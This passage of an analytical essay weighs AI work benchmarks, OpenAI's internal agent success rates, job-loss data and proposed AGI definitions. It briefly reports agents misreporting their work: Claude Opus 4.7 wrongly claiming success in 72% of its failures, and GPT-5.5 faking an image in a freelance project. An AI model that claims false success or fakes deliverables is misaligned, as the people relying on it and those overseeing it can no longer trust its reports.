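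But the MIT curve may be flatter than the true one, because human ratings are noisy. If a model succeeded at 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, and raters gave the wrong verdict one time in five, the measured rates would be 74% and 38%, a gap of 36 points instead of 60. Experts comparing deliverables in GDPval agreed only 71% of the time, so errors on this scale are plausible.

Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the difference from METR either, since the MIT curve was also flat for computer and mathematical occupations, although its tasks differed from METR's. METR mostly uses technical problems with a definite solution, while the MIT raters judged written answers, many of which could be acceptable in different ways. A surge seems more likely on work with a single hidden obstacle, such as a bug, than on work that a manager can accept with minor faults.

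### Two tests that computers mark

Human graders are slow and expensive, so two newer tests use programs for most or all of the marking. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, built from projects that more than 250 professionals had already completed, typically over days or weeks. The AI works on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use, and a script compares its output with the expert's.

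In many tasks, the AI must meet a condition to earn any credit. For instance, if the cutting path it designs for a machine tool would cause a collision, it scores zero however accurate the rest is. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the best overall result in June 2026.

| Difficulty level | Tasks | Completed in full | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
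| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

The system fully completed 24.0% of tasks across all levels but none on the hardest level, so doubling its completion rate there would still give zero. The best system on that level completed one task out of 38 (2.6%), so doubling the record would take one more success. A system's partial-credit score on that level could double without it producing any more usable deliverables.

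OpenAI's 59.3% for Astra probably doesn't measure the same thing as the 24.0%. OpenAI lists Fable 5 at 48.7% in the same row, but Sun and colleagues found that Fable 5, running in Claude Code, completed 22.0% of tasks in full and averaged about 40% with partial credit. OpenAI may have used a different measure, set of tasks or harness. Its table does show Astra modestly ahead of Sol, at 59.3% to 53.6%.

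The other test, *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), focuses on office software. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, a company that connects business applications. They used AI models to write more than 1,200 tasks, based on the kinds of work that Zapier's customers had found difficult to automate. In one task, two meetings clash, and the agent has to find the priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled and post a summary to colleagues. The applications are simulated, and a program checks whether each one ends up with the right data. The test gives no partial credit and has no human baseline.

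The best score in April 2026 was 9.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7. Astra scored 41.4% in September, which is about two doublings in five months. Under all-or-nothing marking, doubling a score can require far fewer errors. Suppose every task consisted of handling 12 emails, with an equal and independent chance of error on each. A system that scored 41.4% would handle 93% of the emails correctly. To double its score to 82.8%, it would have to handle 98.4% correctly, cutting its errors by more than three quarters.

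An office also needs a system that can detect its own failures. In April, Opus 4.7 wrongly reported success in 72% of its failures. For every task it completed, it falsely reported completing between six and seven others, so an employee would have had to check nearly everything. If a later model doubled its score but still couldn't detect its failures, most of that checking would remain.

### Why the scores are so far apart

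The next table gives each test's scores at two dates where a later figure is available. In the MIT row, the dates refer to the models, not the study's publication.

| Test | Time a person needs | What counts as success | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | median 5 hours | an expert prefers it or calls it a tie | 47.6% (October 2025) | none in Astra's launch table |
| Remote Labor Index | median 11.5 hours | a client would accept it, and it is as good as the professional's | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
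| MIT ratings | about 1.5 hours for these scores | minimally sufficient without edits | about 60% (spring 2024) | above 70% (summer 2025) |
| Agents' Last Exam | days or weeks | full marks from a script | 24.0% (June 2026) | 59.3% (September 2026, probably not comparable) |
| AutomationBench | not stated | every required change is correct | 9.9% (April 2026) | 41.4% (September 2026) |

GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index within the same month. This gap, the widest between the tests, must come from differences in the work, the set-up or the marking rather than from AI progress between the tests.

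The kind of file probably accounts for much of the difference in results. Much of GDPval consists of documents, slides and spreadsheets, though it also includes audio, video and design files. The MIT study uses only text. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in 3D design, architecture and animation, where an agent has to operate specialised software and look critically at the result. AI's early successes on the index were mostly in audio, image generation, writing and simple data visualisation.

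A project's size also matters, but the number of parts that must all be right matters more than the number of hours. If a project needs five files and the AI has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole project only 33% of the time. The AI would average 80% on a test that scored each file as a separate task.

AutomationBench shows the effect of missing instructions. When the agent had hint sheets that told it which functions to use and gave clues about what to enter, even small models such as Claude Haiku scored around 80% to 100%. Without the sheets, Haiku scored 1.5% on the same work. It had to discover how to do the work itself, which is often the hard part of a real assignment.

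Where the pass mark is set can change a result just as much. In the MIT study, models from the second quarter of 2024 had an even chance of producing minimally sufficient work on tasks of about three hours. Requiring average quality reduced that length to nine minutes. At the superior level, the models did not have an even chance at any length. All three results come from the same answers, with the pass mark moved by one or two points on a nine-point scale.

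Replacing human graders with an AI judge can also change a system's score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older systems. The judge then reported an automation rate of 17.9% for GPT-5.5, when people had found 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening the three-dimensional model. The AI judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it could help to track progress, but its scores are too inaccurate to determine whether a system has passed a fixed bar.

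Finally, task selection affected the scores. The MIT group kept tasks that GPT-4 predicted a language model would help with, which tends to raise scores, while Zapier made tasks harder when current models solved them too easily, which lowers them. Haiku scored 97% on a separate set of simple office tasks. AutomationBench's low scores in April were therefore partly a result of its design, and some of the later rise may come from newer models handling the specific difficulties that earlier models failed on.

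Agents' Last Exam has a subtler bias because it includes only tasks with a checkable answer. Reproducing a particular existing game would qualify, but "design a role-playing game with monsters" would not. This makes the marking fairer, but it leaves out the part of a designer's job that involves deciding what the game should be.

### How much of the economy do they cover?

People in the 44 occupations GDPval covers earn about $3 trillion a year, between a quarter and a third of all US wages. This gives GDPval the broadest claim to economic importance of the five tests. But the $3 trillion is pay for the whole job, including meetings, phone calls and physical work that GDPval leaves out, and its 30 tasks per occupation are only a small sample of the digital work. A score of 50% therefore wouldn't mean that AI could do $1.5 trillion worth of work.

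The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that needs a conversation with the client or a team, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They acknowledge that even a system with a perfect score might do worse than people on the excluded work. Freelance projects are also easier to separate from their context than most employees' tasks, because a client has already had to describe them to a stranger.

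The MIT study covers nearly every type of occupation, but only the text-based part of the work. Its 73% success rate for installation, maintenance and repair is for tasks like written instructions and reports, not physical work like fixing a boiler. The researchers also suspect that occupations whose workers are hard to recruit for a survey are harder to automate, which would make the study's averages too high.

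Agents' Last Exam has at least one task in each of its 55 fields. GDPval covers 16 of those fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. The comparison favours Agents' Last Exam because its designers drew up the categories, and it counts every field equally, regardless of how many people work in it. AutomationBench covers six business departments and does not estimate their share of the economy.

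None of these five lists tests physical work, so a perfect score on all of them would leave out most of what a nurse, a builder or a cook does. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to be more useful as scores rise, but they don't think high scores would show that AI can take over a whole profession, even a digital one. They review GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and *APEX-Agents* (2026), a set of 480 tasks by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers. They argue that the tasks in all three are too well defined and self-contained to support that conclusion.

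## Why might a system that passes the tests still not replace the worker?

METR gives three reasons why a time horizon of eight hours, a full working day, would not let AI automate all jobs. Employees know things that a newcomer doesn't, horizons vary between fields, and most paid work is messier than a test task. But according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly repost METR's chart of time horizons on X, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

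Employees who already know a system can do some tasks much faster than newcomers. Suppose a payroll fault takes a newcomer eight hours to fix, including seven spent learning how the payroll system works, while the person who has run it for years needs one hour. METR, which times newcomers, would count this as an eight-hour task. An AI with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of fixing the fault, but doing so would save the experienced employee only one hour of work.

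METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a system's horizon is eight hours in software and a hundred times shorter in another field, it can manage only tasks of about five minutes there. Results are uneven even within AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

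Most jobs are messy, in that they involve other people and have aims no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole. Code can pass every automatic check and still be too badly organised for a colleague to maintain.

### Twenty steps in a row

Much of an employee's work also consists of steps that depend on one another. If a project has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happens in the others, then

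chance of finishing the project = pⁿ

With 20 steps, small differences in reliability have a large effect.

| Success per step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A system that scored 90% on a test of single steps would look excellent, but it would fail about seven out of eight projects that required 20 correct steps in a row, assuming errors are independent. To finish 95% of those projects, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

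OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about the company's own use of AI, describes AI research as a chain of stages in which trouble at any one can hold up the rest. Researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs during training and add the successful ideas to the main training run.

The formula assumes that nobody repairs a failed step, which is unfair to people and machines alike. Suppose a system gets each step right 90% of the time, notices a share d of its failures and tries those steps once more, with the same chance of success. Then

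success per step = p + (1 − p) × d × p

| Failures noticed | Success per step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 12% |
| 28% | 92.5% | 21% |
| 80% | 97.2% | 57% |
| All | 99% | 82% |

Claude Opus 4.7's rate on AutomationBench is 28%. A system gains little from retrying if it doesn't notice its own mistakes. Noticing all of them would raise the share of projects it finishes from one in eight to four in five, even if it got no better at the individual steps.

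Retrying also helps only if a later attempt can succeed. GPT-5, for example, failed every attempt at about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks. If half of a system's failures at each step would recur on every retry, perfect checking and unlimited retries would raise its success rate from 90% to at most 95% per step, and from 12% to at most 36% for the project. A colleague could complete the remaining projects, but then the system would not have replaced that colleague.

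However, a system can finish more projects if its failures are concentrated in some of them. Suppose half of a system's projects are familiar and half are unfamiliar, and it succeeds at 99% of steps in the familiar ones and 81% in the unfamiliar ones. Its average is still 90% per step, yet it finishes about 42% of projects, because nearly all the failed steps are in the unfamiliar ones. An employer who could tell the two types apart in advance could give the system the familiar projects and keep people for the rest.

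### The same agents at work

OpenAI has published figures on how well its agents do the jobs its own researchers give them. In a September post, the company announced that it had met a goal set a year earlier, to build an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This goal is a capability bar of a sort, but OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

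To measure success, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine the tasks that researchers delegated to agents and estimate how long each would have taken a person. The analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. In the six months before the post, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The success rate a company reports therefore depends heavily on whether it counts these tasks. If an agent finished 15% of tasks in this range alone, counting those where a person stepped in would raise its success rate to more than 30%.

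A second OpenAI post, in November, gave figures for work without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports them:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In November, the best models could complete tasks of about a working week, according to METR's chart, but OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of the tasks that would take a researcher an afternoon. Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

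We can convert the percentages into rough time horizons with the logistic curve that METR uses. We place each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw the curve through both points.

| Estimated from OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

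By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's chart, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The second row is less reliable than the first because it extends a curve based on tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Still, the estimate suggests how an enthusiast and a sceptic could disagree, from the same company's data, about whether AI at work is improving quickly.

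### Thirty-three times too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compares the 80% horizons that benchmarks imply with those inside OpenAI and Google. Google released data similar to OpenAI's with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. Naam estimates the benchmark horizons from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the relationship between that index and METR's horizons.

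According to Faisal, Naam puts the real 80% horizon at about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. The horizons derived from benchmarks are roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times longer. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years, is more than 100 times too high for both companies. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

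A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If time horizons at work doubled every 3.6 months, the pace on METR's chart, they would reach today's benchmark figure in about a year and a half, so they would lag the benchmark by about that long. If they grow more slowly, as Naam argues, the lag gets longer every month.

One objection Naam answers is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point for his comparison. METR's horizons grow exponentially with the index, so an error of a few points multiplies the horizon. We can check whether this matters by leaving the index out. A 50% horizon of 40 hours, the working week on METR's latest chart, corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven hours if the curve is as steep as GPT-5's. That is 26 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so the choice of index seems to explain little of the gap.

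Another objection is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there, or to make an idea work that never could. By contrast, people have completed most of the tasks in METR's January suite, so those at least are possible. If a share q of OpenAI's tasks is impossible, the success rate on the rest is the reported rate divided by 1 − q, and the horizon changes a good deal:

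| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon on the rest | Seven hours is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 26 |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 16 |
| 20% | 44 minutes | 10 |
| 30% | 78 minutes | 5 |

This is the most damaging objection to the size of Naam's figure. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% overall at any length, so an 80% horizon would be nearly meaningless as a measure of the agent. That might also partly explain why the 80% horizon barely rose between March and October. But more than half of the tasks would have to be impossible to remove the gap entirely, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI's researchers choose tasks that badly.

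Two findings about METR's method reduce the gap further. Nguyen and Fithian showed that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Naam's horizons of nine and 16 minutes both lie in that range, so if office tasks behave like METR's, a slight improvement could raise both horizons to 30 minutes and cut the factors from 41 and 33 to about 12 and 18. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in the human times could change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3, and METR thinks its times are probably too long for people who know the project. A seven-hour horizon could therefore really be three hours. If a fifth of the tasks are also impossible, the remaining factor would be about four.

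Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Outsiders can't settle this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, but that figure is a share of work done under supervision and can't be converted into a success rate. A lead for Anthropic would show at most that the gap is smaller there. It wouldn't explain the gap at OpenAI, where Naam compared the company's models with their own benchmark results.

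Researchers also changed what they delegated. The Rundown AI points out that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have raised OpenAI's success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of exploratory ones. If the routine share rises from a quarter to three quarters, its success rate rises from 30% to 50% with no improvement in the agent. A shift toward harder tasks would instead hide some of the agents' progress, and OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time.

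Selection also affects the level of the success rate. People mostly delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, so its success rate on everything a researcher does would presumably be lower than 46%, which would widen Naam's gap.

A factor of 33 is therefore too precise, and a reasonable range is about four to several dozen. Even a factor of four is enough to mislead an employer. If benchmark results suggest that a system can be trusted with a morning's work, it would be equally reliable only on tasks of about an hour.

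### Work without an answer key

METR has tried to test some of the work that its original tasks leave out. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

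The models are improving at designing evaluations too. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Evidently a design can come close to an acceptable standard and still not be one METR would use. To know how bad a result of zero is, we would also need to know how often a capable new employee's first design is useful, since many human researchers' ideas don't work out.

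Faisal reports that METR has only a few judgment tasks and that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. Both make it hard to predict how fast models will improve. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

Training methods may explain the weakness. Developers train models for coding and mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a computer can check. They can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction, where success is vague and may take years to become clear. OpenAI's researchers described a similar pattern in interviews for the November post, criticising the agents' research judgment and complaining about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped to generate key insights for its successor,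 GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

Many jobs involve important judgments that take up little of the worker's time. A manager might spend 39 hours of a 40-hour week on reports and correspondence and one hour deciding which of two products to cancel. An AI that did only the 39 hours of paperwork, but did it perfectly, would score 97.5% on a test weighted by time. The company would still need someone to make the decision, though it might need fewer managers.

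### Replacement below human level

An employer can cut staff long before AI matches any of them, by reorganising the work. If ten people each spend half their time drafting documents and half meeting clients, a system that can only draft documents can't do anyone's whole job. But if it takes over all the drafting, five people can meet all the clients, and the other five lose their jobs unless the firm finds more clients. If cheaper documents double the demand for the service, the firm still needs all ten.

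Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their problems to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Its members stayed and worked on other improvements, so the agents took over one of their tasks but did not replace them.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about a hypothetical trade. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, even though agents at the company failed at most afternoon-length tasks and staff complained about their judgment. Respondents didn't have to act on their answers, and people who build AI may overrate it, but the survey shows that a team can value an agent highly without regarding it as a researcher's equal.

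Some buyers will also accept lower quality. In the MIT study of workers' ratings, models could handle far longer tasks when the work only had to be minimally sufficient than when it had to be of average quality. A company that needs only passable product descriptions can use such a system for much more of the work than a company that wants good ones. A test that compares the system with a skilled professional won't show this, because it sets a higher standard than the first company would pay for.

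Price matters at least as much. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer only if the AI fails. With c for the cost of an AI attempt and the time to check it, w for its success rate and F for the freelancer's fee,

expected cost = c + (1 − w) × F

Trying AI first saves money when the cost of an attempt and a check (c) is less than the freelancer's price (w) times the share of projects the AI completes (F). The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, and the best system completed 15.8% of projects, so the limit for c is about $32. If c is $10, the client's average bill falls from $200 to about $178, and freelancers lose nearly one project in six even though the system fails at the rest. If c is $50, hiring a freelancer directly is cheaper.

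Under the same formula, a system that is as good as a person may still not replace one if it costs too much. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 230 working days, that comes to about $550,000. A laboratory may find this worthwhile for a top researcher, but few employers would spend it to replace an ordinary office worker.

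For some purposes a low success rate is enough. Lewis points out that AI that made even occasional scientific breakthroughs could be transformative, and that raising its success rate would be a minor bonus. But people have to be able to recognise the successes. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on 6 October. The next day it revised 14 of the manuscripts and withdrew three others, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it. Many of the results came with versions that a computer can check, which makes it practical to search for the correct ones. A hospital would find it harder to tell brilliant treatment plans from mistaken ones.

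### What has happened to jobs

Call centres are the clearest candidate for replacement so far. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment in the industry has fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

In December 2023 the leading models were of GPT-4's generation. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 27% on their AGI test, with a zero for hearing and speech. If chatbots caused even part of the decline, they began replacing workers while still far below a general human bar.

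The timing alone can't show that chatbots caused the decline. Companies also reduce call-centre staff when they improve their websites or when customers buy less, and Revelio's figure doesn't separate these causes. The decline also hasn't reached every country. The Philippine industry association says contact-centre and business-process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *The Straits Times*. Some of that growth could be work that moved from richer countries, in which case some operators in those countries may have lost their jobs to workers in the Philippines rather than to chatbots.

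A narrower measure is the number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, which is small for the American labour market. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above trend. That is more than all the layoffs it counts, though laid-off graphic designers are unlikely to get those jobs.

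A count of this kind can be too high or too low. A company that hired too many people may blame its layoffs on AI because investors like to hear that it is modernising. Another may avoid mentioning AI to protect its reputation. The count also misses firms that stop replacing people who leave, and freelancers whose clients stop hiring them. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, so AI has clearly not replaced workers in general, but the rate would be much the same if AI had replaced a few hundred thousand people who then found other work.

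### Sufficient, necessary or neither?

Evidence from inside OpenAI suggests that passing a general bar isn't enough for a system to take over a worker's job. The company's models had excellent benchmark results and met its own definition of a research intern, but they still needed people to choose the work, rescue failed attempts and judge the results. A bar could test more of these abilities, for example by requiring a system to work for six months in an office with real colleagues and no special help. Passing would then be much stronger evidence that the system could replace a worker, but mostly in that job and that office, and the employer would still have to compare the system's price with a salary.

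A system can also replace workers without passing the tests. Spreadsheet programs long ago took over work that clerks did by hand. Current AI can remove jobs by doing part of the work cheaply, so that an office of ten people needs fewer staff. The fall in call-centre employment may already be an example.

So passing a general bar is neither sufficient nor necessary for replacing a particular group of workers. Still, a system that does better on varied, realistic tasks is more likely to be useful in a given job, and an employer has good reason to take seriously a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months. But the employer learns more from the system's error rate on the firm's own tasks, and from the cost of finding those errors, than from its score on a general test.

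General ability matters more if the question is whether AI could replace nearly all workers. As long as people will pay for some tasks that AI does badly, some displaced workers can move to them. Revelio found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. AI that matched people at almost everything, at a lower price, would close off most of those moves. Replacement on that scale probably does require something close to human-level general ability, and that ability would have to include physical work, which most general capability bars leave out.

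## What could be used in place of one fixed bar?

There is still a good case for having a fixed capability bar, even though passing it is neither sufficient nor necessary for replacing a worker. A bar can be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary. People don't suddenly become wiser at eighteen, but a fixed voting age means that officials don't have to judge each voter's maturity and can't bias those judgments in their own favor.

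A bar published in advance limits people in the AI industry in a similar way. Marcus complains that some people shift their goalposts and others avoid stating any, sometimes writing entire essays about the implications of AGI without defining it. If Brockman and Huang had each named a test and a score in 2025, anyone could have checked their announcements in September 2026.

A bar also lets people score forecasts of AGI, which they can't do unless they agree on whether it has arrived. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 would get a penalty of 0.04 if it arrived by then and 0.64 if it didn't.

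The wording of the question also affects the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasting websites have to use narrow criteria that someone can check. RAND points out that narrow targets are easier to reach, which probably makes these sites' dates earlier.

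Laws are harder to enforce without a bar. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is closer to what most researchers call AGI than to superintelligence. The definition doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with or how many tasks it must perform, so it is unclear whether it already covers Astra.

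However, a regulator and a court may need different bars. A precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the system has a dangerous ability, L is the loss the precaution would prevent and C is its cost. If the precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million, it is worth taking at any probability above 5%. A court deciding whether one company owes another money would usually want AGI to be more likely than not. The same test result could therefore justify the precaution but not the payment.

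### Are existing definitions good enough for a verdict?

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a framework for judging definitions of AGI. It asks only whether a definition would let independent evaluators settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. A definition could do badly on this and still be useful for forecasting or early warning. The framework scores each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

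- **Testability:** could competent evaluators run a test and get the same result?
- **Generality:** must the system succeed across a broad range of areas set in advance, or in conditions it wasn't prepared for?
- **Autonomy:** does the definition say whether the system must set its own goals? (Either answer can score high, but silence scores low.)
- **Comparison standard:** does it specify which people, or what other standard, the system must match?
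- **Stability:** do changes apply only to later results, and can people still interpret the older ones?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. The audit has no score, and the framework doesn't add the other five into a total.

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
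|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| OpenAI's Charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency, with the ARC tests | high | high | partial | high | partial |

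Aguilera Briones put together the definition in the top row from common claims, so its low scores depend partly on the wording. The framework also includes the view that no single definition is possible or desirable. That view scores low on testability and gets no score on the other criteria, because it contains nothing to test.

None of the definitions scores high on stability. ARC Prize, for example, replaced its first test openly and explained why, but scores on the two versions can't be compared directly. The high mark for testability seems generous for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because their scheme leaves much to the tester's judgement.

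Aguilera Briones then applies the framework to the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the definition in the top row could support the claim if people accepted the choice of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition did not support it, because it requires a system to match an educated adult in every domain, including memory. The ARC tests didn't support the claim either, and *Levels of AGI* rated the systems it covered only as Emerging. OpenAI's definition couldn't settle the question without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

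Aguilera Briones concludes that the claim may be true, but that nobody can settle it publicly until someone specifies the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and the procedure for certifying a result. This conclusion has held up better than the individual verdicts, because the claim is still worded as vaguely as before. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition scored 24%, but Astra has since cleared ARC Prize's bar on a later test.

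Aguilera Briones acknowledges an important weakness in the framework. One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned all the scores. The framework is supposed to promote agreement between evaluators, but nobody has tested whether others would reach the same scores.

The audit may be most useful to governments that adopt tests written elsewhere. Aguilera Briones cites an index of 19 Latin American countries that together produce about 6.6% of world output but receive 1.12% of global AI investment. Few of them could write and maintain their own AGI test, but they could check who controls a test from abroad and refuse revisions that don't suit them.

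### Profiles, renewed tests and panels

Two opposing parties should be able to apply any replacement for a single bar and agree on the result. The replacement should also be hard for a developer to game, it should last, and a decision-maker should be able to use it to decide what to do.

One option is to publish a profile of abilities with no overall verdict, as Burnell and colleagues do with their ten cognitive faculties. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, take a similar approach to what counts as an AI agent. They describe systems on five dimensions, including autonomy and the ability to learn, and collect separate measures for each. One measure of tool use gives a system 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool. A system that uses tools well eight times and misuses them twice averages 0.6, and there is no obvious way to weigh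 that average against a score for navigation.

Two parties can agree on a profile more easily than on a verdict, because they don't have to agree on weights. If one test saturates, a tester can replace it and keep the rest. But a company can still advertise the dimension on which its system does best. A contract also can't tie payment to a profile unless somebody adds thresholds, and those thresholds amount to a bar with several parts.

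Another option is to keep renewing the test under published rules. RAND warns that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. It recommends new questions every month, tests generated by a program as needed, and secret questions under strict access controls. It also wants organisations outside the leading laboratories to run these tests.

It is hard to keep the threshold equivalent from one version to the next. Suppose the accountancy body with the 50 broken spreadsheets writes 50 new ones and gives both sets to the same accountants. If they average 74% on the old set and 66% on the new one, the body can set the new bar at 66%. An AI system that scored 76% on the old set still counts as having passed version 1. But the new set may be harder for machines in ways that don't affect people, so a system could pass one version and fail the other without any change in its ability.

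Secret questions make the test harder to game but also harder to check. A company that fails can't inspect the question it disputes, so both sides have to trust the tester. Publishing the questions after each round would help, but the tester would then have to write more of them. Replacing the questions also keeps the measurement current, but people still have to decide what to do with the results.

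A panel of judges can handle cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, such as a system that passes by exploiting a loophole. Individual judges make mistakes, but a larger panel can correct some of them. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If we treat their verdicts as yes-or-no answers with independent errors, each expert was right about 82% of the time, and a majority of five would be right about 96%.

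However, judges would disagree about AGI mainly because they define it differently, and adding more judges wouldn't fix that. Whoever appoints the panel could then largely determine the result. Written criteria reduce this risk, and so does letting both sides approve the judges, as Marcus and Brundage did for their bet. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 moved certification outside OpenAI, but Aguilera Briones notes that the public couldn't read the full agreement or appeal. A panel does give a decision-maker a verdict, though it may take months.

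### Separate thresholds for separate decisions

RAND advises decision-makers to treat AGI as "a family of related concepts". These include AI that can do most economically valuable work, AI that beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and AI that can automate nearly all AI research. In 2024 war games, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

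RAND also separates the date when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside one company, from the date when people widely use it and the date when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. RAND wants safety measures to respond to capabilities, since a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. Policies for workers can wait for evidence from the labour market.

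It suggests two concrete triggers for reconsidering plans that assume slow progress: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the substantial automation of more than 50% of AI research. Even these need more detail. For instance, Anthropic's figure of 26% for Claude is a share of supervised work, so it doesn't put the company halfway to the 50% trigger.

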